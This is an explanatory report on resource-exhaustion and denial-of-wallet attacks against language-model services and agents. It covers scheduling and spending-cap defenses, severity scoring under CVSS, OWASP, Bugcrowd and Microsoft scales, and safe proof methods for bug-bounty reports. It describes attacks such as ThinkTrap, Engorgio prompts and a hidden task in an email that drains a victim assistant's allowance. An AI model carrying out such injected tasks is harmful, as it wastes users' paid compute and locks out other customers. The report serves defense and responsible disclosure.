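A time limit stops a request after a set number of seconds. At 50 tokens per second, a one-minute limit cuts off an answer at 3,000 tokens. If an attack slows the server to 10 tokens per second, the same limit cuts off any answer longer than 600 tokens, including those for ordinary customers.

Developers can set deadlines in their own software too, but retries can keep a request running past them. OpenAI warns that a timeout for each attempt isn't necessarily a deadline for the whole operation. Its official code libraries automatically retry some failed requests, and a developer's own code may retry them again. If the library makes three attempts per call and the developer's code calls it six times, one user request becomes 18 attempts.

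According to Google's *Billing*, Gemini API customers don't pay for the tokens in requests that fail with certain errors, but those requests still count against their quota.

### Taking turns on a shared server

Fair scheduling doesn't require guessing which prompts are hostile. In tests by Li and colleagues, the scheduler that withstood ThinkTrap let each request generate a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, before sending it to the back of the queue. An ordinary answer might finish in its first turn, while a 32,000-token answer needs 32 turns.

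However, it repeatedly interrupted customers who needed long reasoning. The team also warns that several attackers acting at once could fill the queue and make ordinary users wait again.

The *PD3F* system gives each user a separate queue and a reputation score. It compares the time, memory, processor use and length of each request with those of ordinary requests, and lowers the user's score if the request looks abnormal. Users with higher scores go first. The score also sets a soft limit on the length of answers:

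limit = minimum + (score / starting score) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum limit is twice the average answer length. If answers average 500 tokens and the maximum limit is 32,000, a user whose score has halved gets a limit of 16,500 tokens, halfway between the minimum and the maximum. Past that limit, the server raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which an Engorgio prompt lowers.

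Zhang and colleagues tested the system on six open models and report that it let through up to 500% more ordinary requests during an attack. Its weakness is that new accounts start with a full score, so someone with many accounts could abandon each one as its score fell. A legitimate customer with unusual work would be stuck with a low score. API customers can't install a scheduler like this themselves, because it has to run on the provider's servers.

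### Limits on a whole agent task

Stopping a malicious tool requires a limit on the steps, tool calls or tokens in the whole task.

Anthropic offers a task budget, a beta feature that the developer must switch on. The developer chooses a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and the model receives a running countdown as it works. But Anthropic describes the budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it. The budget also doesn't count text that the agent resends at each step, although the customer pays for it. This rereading cost up to $2.29 per task in the earlier malicious-tool example. A developer who wants a firm limit has to count steps or tokens in their own code and stop the agent when it reaches the limit.

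A limit of ten tool calls would end most long chains, but it would also cut off a coding task that needs 200. *OTora* tests a more flexible rule, which stops the agent if any one turn uses far more reasoning tokens than usual. Stricter versions stopped more legitimate tasks. Attacks that evaded one version of the rule still multiplied the amount of reasoning by 9.2, because they spread the extra work over many turns. Counting tokens over the whole task would catch this, but the developer would need to know roughly how long the task should take.

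### Spending caps and alerts

The last control is a limit on spending. Some spending limits stop requests and others only send a warning, and the settings can look very similar. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that a developer can enter a monthly amount, but requests continue past it unless the developer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a similar choice between alerts alone and an enforced cap. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes a workspace cap that rejects requests once the customer reaches it.

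| Limit | On by default? | What happens when a customer reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month | Yes, except for customers with custom terms | Requests fail until the next month or a higher limit |
| Anthropic, customer's own spend limit | No | Requests fail |
| OpenAI, monthly usage limit for the customer's tier | Yes | Requests fail |
| OpenAI, spend alert | No | The customer gets a notification and requests continue |
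| OpenAI, hard spend limit | No | Requests fail, sometimes after a slight overrun |
| Google, tier cap from $250 to $100,000 or more | Yes, except for invoiced accounts | Service pauses until the next month |
| Google, project cap | No | Service pauses, possibly after an overrun |

The default caps can be far above what a small customer expects to spend. Under Google's current rules, a company that pays $180 a month for the Gemini API, like the one in Mexico, would qualify for the $2,000 tier soon after its first payment and could reach the top tier, with a cap of at least $20,000, within about six months. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says these upgrades are automatic. A customer who wants a lower limit has to set a project cap.

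Even a hard cap takes time to work. Google warns that its billing data can lag by about ten minutes. The thief who used the Mexican company's key spent about $29 a minute on average, so a ten-minute delay would have added roughly $290. Google Cloud also finishes and bills any requests already in progress. If a thousand requests costing $1.28 each are running when the cap takes effect, they add $1,280 to the bill.

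A spending cap that works can also keep a product offline for weeks. An attacker who runs a lowest-tier Claude Fable 5.2 account at its output limit reaches the $500 monthly cap in about two hours. If this happens on the first day of the month, the product may be offline for four weeks unless the developer gets a higher limit.

### Broken limits, unset limits and long answers

A documented limit that fails is a good subject for a bounty report because the vendor has promised something specific and can fix the fault. In 2024, OpenAI told customers on its settings page for project limits that requests beyond the limit "will be rejected" (quoted by Willison in *OpenAI*). In the forum thread *How monthly usage limit works?*, a customer with a $20 hard limit reported almost $90 of usage and said that calls still went through days later. Another customer wrote in *Project limits not being respected*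 that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong.

These are customers' own descriptions, and OpenAI's current guide describes a hard limit that stops requests. But they illustrate how a spending limit can fail. The vendor can fix such a failure by enforcing the limit or correcting the documentation. Ordinary requests are enough to demonstrate the problem in a bug report.

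Whether exceeding a limit is a bug depends on what the vendor promised. OpenAI documents slight overruns and Google documents a ten-minute delay, so neither is a bug, but a cap that still hasn't worked after several days is. Anthropic doesn't promise that a model will stay within its task budget, but a response longer than the developer's maximum output would show a failure. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists different error codes for an organisation's spend limit, a project's spend limit and the usage limit that OpenAI assigns. A researcher can use these codes to show which limit should have stopped a request.

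If a developer never set an available limit, the fault is usually in the developer's configuration. A shop that entered a monthly amount but left OpenAI's hard limit off can't reasonably claim that the limit failed. It might persuade OpenAI that the settings page is confusing, but that is a complaint about design or documentation. A limit that the vendor doesn't offer is harder to classify. For example, Anthropic doesn't support task budgets in its coding agent, Claude Code. A researcher could call this a missing control, but Anthropic could equally treat it as a feature request.

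When a model gives a long answer within its limits, the triager can reproduce the answer but has no failed check to send to an engineer. Blocking the prompt would leave many others that work just as well, and training the model to write less would affect customers who want long answers.

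## Rating severity and proving the flaw without an outage

A bounty report needs a severity rating as well as a description of the flaw, and in many programs the rating determines the reward. Several public classification systems list compute exhaustion without rating its severity, and those that do rate it mostly measure lost service and leave out the cost of the compute.

### Lists that name the risk

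OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, ranks the ten main risks of applications built on language models. In the latest edition, released in August (OWASP, 2026), "unbounded consumption" ranks sixth, up from tenth in the 2025 edition (SC Media, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*).

The 2025 entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, puts the fault in the application, which "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model). On that wording, the weakness is the missing control rather than the long answer. The entry covers input floods, denial of wallet and "resource-intensive queries", which is the closest match for a runaway prompt. It also covers copying a model by querying it heavily, though an attacker who does that wants the answers rather than to waste resources. According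 to jj900314's *淺談OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption* (2026), the new edition also names large-context abuse, where the load comes from the amount of text the model has to process.

MITRE, a US non-profit, catalogues attackers' techniques against AI systems in a database called ATLAS. Its "Denial of AI Service" technique includes both floods of requests and inputs crafted to cause a lot of useless computation. A separate technique, "Cost Harvesting", covers queries that raise the victim's running costs, whether or not the service fails. OWASP puts outages and increased costs under one heading.

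MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which classifies mistakes in software instead of attacks. MITRE discourages people from assigning its broad entry, CWE-400 (uncontrolled resource consumption), to individual flaws, partly because they tend to use it whenever resources run out, whatever the cause. CWE-770 (allocation of resources without limits or throttling) is more specific and fits vLLM's lack of a limit on the number of alternative answers. CWE-405 covers cases where an attacker can, with little effort, make the system do far more work.

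OWASP links its 2026 list to both ATLAS and CWE, so a researcher can easily put all three labels on one report, but the vocabulary is still settling. Zhang (2026) describes the area as emerging and aims to clarify its boundaries in the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*.

These labels don't determine whether a program pays. OWASP ranks risks across an industry, so sixth place doesn't measure how serious a particular bug is, and Anthropic's exclusion for denial-of-service reports still applies to one titled "Unbounded Consumption". A precise CWE number helps the engineer more than it helps the researcher earn a reward. CWE-770 means that a limit is missing, and the researcher can specify which one in the report.

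### What a CVSS score counts

GitLab scores bounty reports with CVSS, a formula that rates a flaw's effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. For availability, "High" means the attacker can deny access completely, or a partial loss has serious direct consequences. "Low" means slower performance or interruptions without a complete loss of service.

Suppose a flaw affects only availability, and only in the component that contains it. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the score is then:

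impact = 6.42 × availability

exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges × user interaction

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

The availability value is 0.56 for High, 0.22 for Low and 0 for None. An attack over a network is 0.85, and low complexity is 0.77. The privileges factor is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.62 if a basic one is enough. User interaction is 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim has to act. The whole score is zero if the impact is zero.

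A flaw that lets an attacker with a basic account stop a server scores 3.60 for impact and 2.84 for exploitability, and the sum rounds up to 6.5. Two of the three vLLM flaws in the earlier table have this score. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a flaw in a software library for industrial communication that attackers can exploit without an account, but that has only a low effect on availability. The formula gives it 5.3, and it would score 7.5 if it caused a complete outage.

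The CVSS formula has no term for money. If a script runs up $11,000 a day in charges on the shop's chatbot while the chatbot keeps answering everyone, the availability impact is None and the score is 0.0. CVSS lets an organisation give extra weight to availability on systems it depends on, but the score stays at 0.0 because that weight is multiplied by an impact of zero.

With a hard spending cap, the same script would take the chatbot offline, so availability would be High and an attack by an anonymous visitor would score 7.5. The shop with the cap would get a much higher score despite losing far less money. A researcher reporting denial of wallet should therefore find out what happens when the budget runs out and state the cost in dollars next to the score, because the score doesn't measure it.

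CVSS also ignores the number of victims, except to the extent that it affects how complete the outage is.

### Red Hat and Bugcrowd

Red Hat's severity scale for flaws in the AI models it supplies has four levels. A flaw rates Moderate, the third-highest, if an attacker can use it to cause "denial of service-like conditions" on the model through an inference endpoint, the address that accepts prompts. As on Microsoft's scale, the top two levels are for flaws that let an attacker read or change other users' data or act on their behalf, and the rating depends on whether the victim has to do anything.

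The scale doesn't specify how long the model must be slow or how many people must be affected. It also applies only to models, not to the software that serves them, which may explain why Red Hat could rate vLLM's header flaw Important. A researcher who finds an outage should therefore work out whether the fault is in the model or the server before citing either rating.

Bugcrowd's ratings affect payment more directly, because it runs OpenAI's programs. Its *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* assigns many kinds of flaw a starting priority from P1, the most urgent, to P5. In December 2023 Bugcrowd added an entry for excessive resource consumption through prompt injection and set its priority to "Varies", which leaves the decision to the triager. The entry did not distinguish an attack that slows a whole application from one that affects a single tenant.

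In other areas Bugcrowd does rate denial of service by its reach. In the blockchain entries it added in February 2025, an attack that disables a whole node is P1, while one that disables a single function of a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) is P3. A similar division would suit AI services. Bugcrowd's *Changelogs* (2026) records two later updates to the taxonomy, one in August 2025 that expanded its cloud security entries and one in March 2026 that let customers receive suggested CVSS scores. A researcher should check the current AI entries before quoting a priority.

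The starting severity also depends on the category. Bugcrowd's general entry for prompt injection starts at P1, so hidden text that drains a victim's allowance could start at P1 under that entry but at "Varies" under another. A triager would probably lower the P1 after seeing that the attack exposed no data.

### How Microsoft rated denial of service before language models

Microsoft's much older *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, an illustrative guide with a 2018 copyright date, covers the details that Red Hat leaves out. It rates denial of service on servers by whether the effect lasts, whether the attacker must log in, and whether the flaw exists in a default or common setup.

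| Effect | Anonymous, common setup | Anonymous, unusual setup | Logged in, common setup | Logged in, unusual setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Important | Important | Moderate | Moderate |
| Temporary, with amplification | Important | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Temporary | Moderate | Low | Low | Low |

Microsoft calls an outage permanent if an administrator has to restart or reinstall something, or if a flaw makes the system restart automatically. The second condition would help a researcher whose prompt crashes a server that restarts itself within seconds. Google's program may not count such an outage as "persistent".

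Amplification has a stricter meaning here than in the ReasoningBomb paper. The response must be orders of magnitude larger than the attack, and the target must be unable to work normally and take some time to recover. A 60-token puzzle that produces 17,000 tokens easily meets the size requirement. If it doesn't slow anyone else's requests, it fails the other two requirements and gets no rating, despite its ratio of 287.

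Anonymous attacks rate higher in severity because a login leaves a record that can identify the attacker. That reasoning is weaker for an AI service with a free tier. If an attacker can open thousands of accounts with throwaway email addresses, they are practically anonymous even when logged in.

Two of the guide's examples closely resemble prompt attacks. In the first, a database user runs a stored procedure that takes up the whole processor for a few minutes, which the guide rates Moderate. In the second, a single remote client uses up all of a server's sessions or memory by keeping sessions open, much as long answers hold slots. The guide rates this Important, or Moderate if the attack takes many clients.

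Microsoft's current severity list for Windows gives a lower rating, Moderate, to a flaw if the attacker has to hold connections open for the outage to continue. But it rates a flaw Important if one guest virtual machine can deny service to another guest on the same hardware, even though the attacker is a legitimate customer. This is the nearest conventional equivalent to one AI tenant slowing another. The comparison is imperfect because keeping guests apart is one of the main purposes of virtual machines, whereas developers built batching software mostly to share a GPU efficiently. An AI provider has a boundary that an attacker can break if it promises customers reserved capacity, but may not have one if it promises only its best effort.

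### One prompt with three kinds of victim

Suppose a prompt reliably makes a model generate 32,000 tokens. An attacker could type it into their own chat, keeping that chat busy for ten minutes. They could also email it to someone whose assistant summarises the inbox every morning, where the hidden task would use up that person's allowance and leave them without any until the next day. Or they could send it repeatedly from an ordinary account until every tenant on a shared server waits longer.

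| | Own chat | One victim locked out | All tenants slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 0.0 | 5.3 or 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Red Hat's scale, if it applied | No vulnerability | Unclear | Moderate |
| Microsoft's 2018 matrix | No rating | Important | Moderate |
| Bugcrowd, March 2025 | Varies | Varies, or P1 as prompt injection | Varies |

Slowing down only the attacker's own chat gets a CVSS score of zero because the service remains available to everyone entitled to it. A triager has good reason to reject a researcher's argument that the slow chat is itself a "Low" loss of availability, because it would then score 4.3, the same as slowing down all tenants.

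The score for the locked-out victim depends on what counts as the affected component. If the component is the whole assistant service, one person's lockout is a Low loss of availability and the score is 5.3, which CVSS labels Medium. If it is the victim's own assistant, the loss is complete and the score is 7.5, which is High. Both readings are defensible, and the choice can greatly affect payment. On the public price list that GitHub (2026) introduced in July, a Medium flaw earns $2,000 and a High one $5,000.

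On either reading, locking out one person scores higher than slowing down all tenants, because the email's sender needs no account on the service and the victim does nothing, whereas the attacker on the shared server needs an account. If the victim had to ask for the summary, the scores would fall to 4.3 and 6.5, the same as for slowing down all tenants and cutting them all off, respectively. Most people would consider it worse to harm thousands of customers than one, so the report should give the number of victims separately.

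Microsoft's matrix gives the same order for a similar reason. Under it, the email counts as an anonymous attack and the flood of long prompts as an authenticated one. Both are temporary with amplification, since the service recovers without an administrator but not immediately. In the Little's law example, a long answer held its slot for 640 seconds, so the last one would finish about ten minutes after the attacker stopped. But the matrix may not be the right tool for the email, because Microsoft wrote it for servers that fail, not allowances that run out.

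### What a researcher can show safely

Programs have become stricter about requiring proof of harm. GitHub's *Raising the bar* requires a working proof of concept with demonstrated impact, and calls a report incomplete if it says "this could lead to" some harm without showing it. But slowing down a shared server affects real customers, and GitHub, Anthropic and Google all tell researchers not to disrupt their services. Researchers can partly avoid this conflict by testing each step of the attack where it harms nobody.

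To test an attack on one victim, the researcher can use two of their own accounts and record the allowance before and after the assistant reads the hostile email. A second email of the same length without the hidden task serves as a control, because any long email uses tokens. The researcher can let the allowance run out once and save the error message to prove the lockout.

How the injected prompt reaches the AI tool matters as much as the measurement. GitHub considers prompt injection the user's responsibility if it comes from content the user chose to give the tool, so a test in which the victim pastes a stranger's web page into a chat would probably fail. A test with an unsolicited email that the assistant reads automatically is much harder to dismiss, because the victim never decided to trust the email.

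For shared servers, a researcher can run a local copy of open software such as vLLM, with one program sending the attack and another sending ordinary requests. The report should state how long the ordinary requests wait for their first token, with and without the attack. It should also give the software version, hardware, settings and background load, since the Fill and Squeeze attack stopped working in its original tests when the model was spread over eight GPUs. A control using the same number of legitimate long documents helps here too. If those documents delay the ordinary requests just as much, the delay is due to the server's limited capacity rather than a flaw.

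A local test can't show how a commercial provider schedules requests. On a hosted service, the researcher can instead run one limited test of the control that should have stopped the attack. Suppose a provider promises in its documentation that an account can have at most five requests in progress. The researcher could test that limit by sending 20 simultaneous requests, each capped at 50 output tokens. Together they would generate at most 1,000 tokens, cost no more than four cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, and finish within seconds. If the service accepts all 20 at once, the researcher has shown that the control failed without sending a long prompt. If the provider never promised such a cap, the result shows only how the service works.

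A report can combine these results. One long answer on the researcher's own account shows how much compute a request uses, the small parallel test shows how many requests the service accepts, and the local test shows what happens when a server fills up. The conclusion that other customers would wait is still an inference, and the researcher should state that in the report. Google's promise to consider a flaw's maximum impact would help such a report, but GitHub might call the report incomplete.

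Only the provider can safely test the last step on its own systems. A researcher can send the evidence so far and ask for permission to continue, preferably on an isolated machine. The request should name a maximum number of prompts, a time window and somebody who can stop the test. The provider may prefer to run the test alone, since only its engineers can see the load on each server. A company that excludes denial of service from its program has little reason to agree, but asking takes little effort and keeps the researcher within the rules.

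Apple's report criteria are a useful check before submitting a report to any company. Apple wants a report to describe the behaviour the researcher expected and the behaviour they observed, the security or privacy mechanism the attack bypassed, and the control, data or privilege the attacker gains. A researcher can provide all of this for a bypassed quota, but not for a long answer that stays within the limits.

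### The report floods of 2026

Companies demanded stronger proof partly because they were receiving far more reports. AI tools made it much easier to find real flaws and to write convincing reports of imaginary ones. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub describes a sharp increase in submissions that lack a proof of concept, present attacks that work only in theory, or cover findings already on its ineligible list.

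On July 27, GitHub moved its highest rewards into a permanent invitation-only program, where a Critical flaw earns at least $30,000, compared with $10,000 in the public program. Researchers qualify with one Critical finding, two High, four Medium or seven Low. In the public program, newcomers can submit up to four reports while they build a track record.

In June, Apple limited how many security reports a researcher can have open at once and added a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* also let the company remove people who repeatedly submit false claims, including AI-generated reports that no human has checked.

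The cap also stopped at least one report that deserved attention. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) describes Bynario, a security start-up that used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. One of the bugs could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario had reached its limit after five reports that year and couldn't submit it. Apple contacted the company after the Financial Times took up the story.

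Google went furthest by freezing its open-source program in October. Markovic notes that the freeze doesn't affect reports submitted earlier and that Google may still accept some flaws through its Cloud program. Bugcrowd also says that AI-generated reports are straining its queues, and it now fast-tracks researchers with a record of accurate submissions.

All of these companies give the number or quality of reports as the reason for the changes, and none links them to denial of service. Several exclusions for denial of service are older than the flood of reports. Google's freeze hardly affects denial-of-service reports, because the frozen category was for flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data. A flaw that only made software unavailable did not clearly qualify even before October.

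The indirect effect is probably larger. An AI tool can write a plausible claim of compute exhaustion in seconds, but a triager needs careful measurements to check it. A newcomer limited to four submissions at GitHub would be unwise to use one on a prompt that only produces a long answer. Even if the report persuaded GitHub to document an output limit, the newcomer would probably receive branded merchandise, which GitHub now gives instead of money for fixes without significant security impact.
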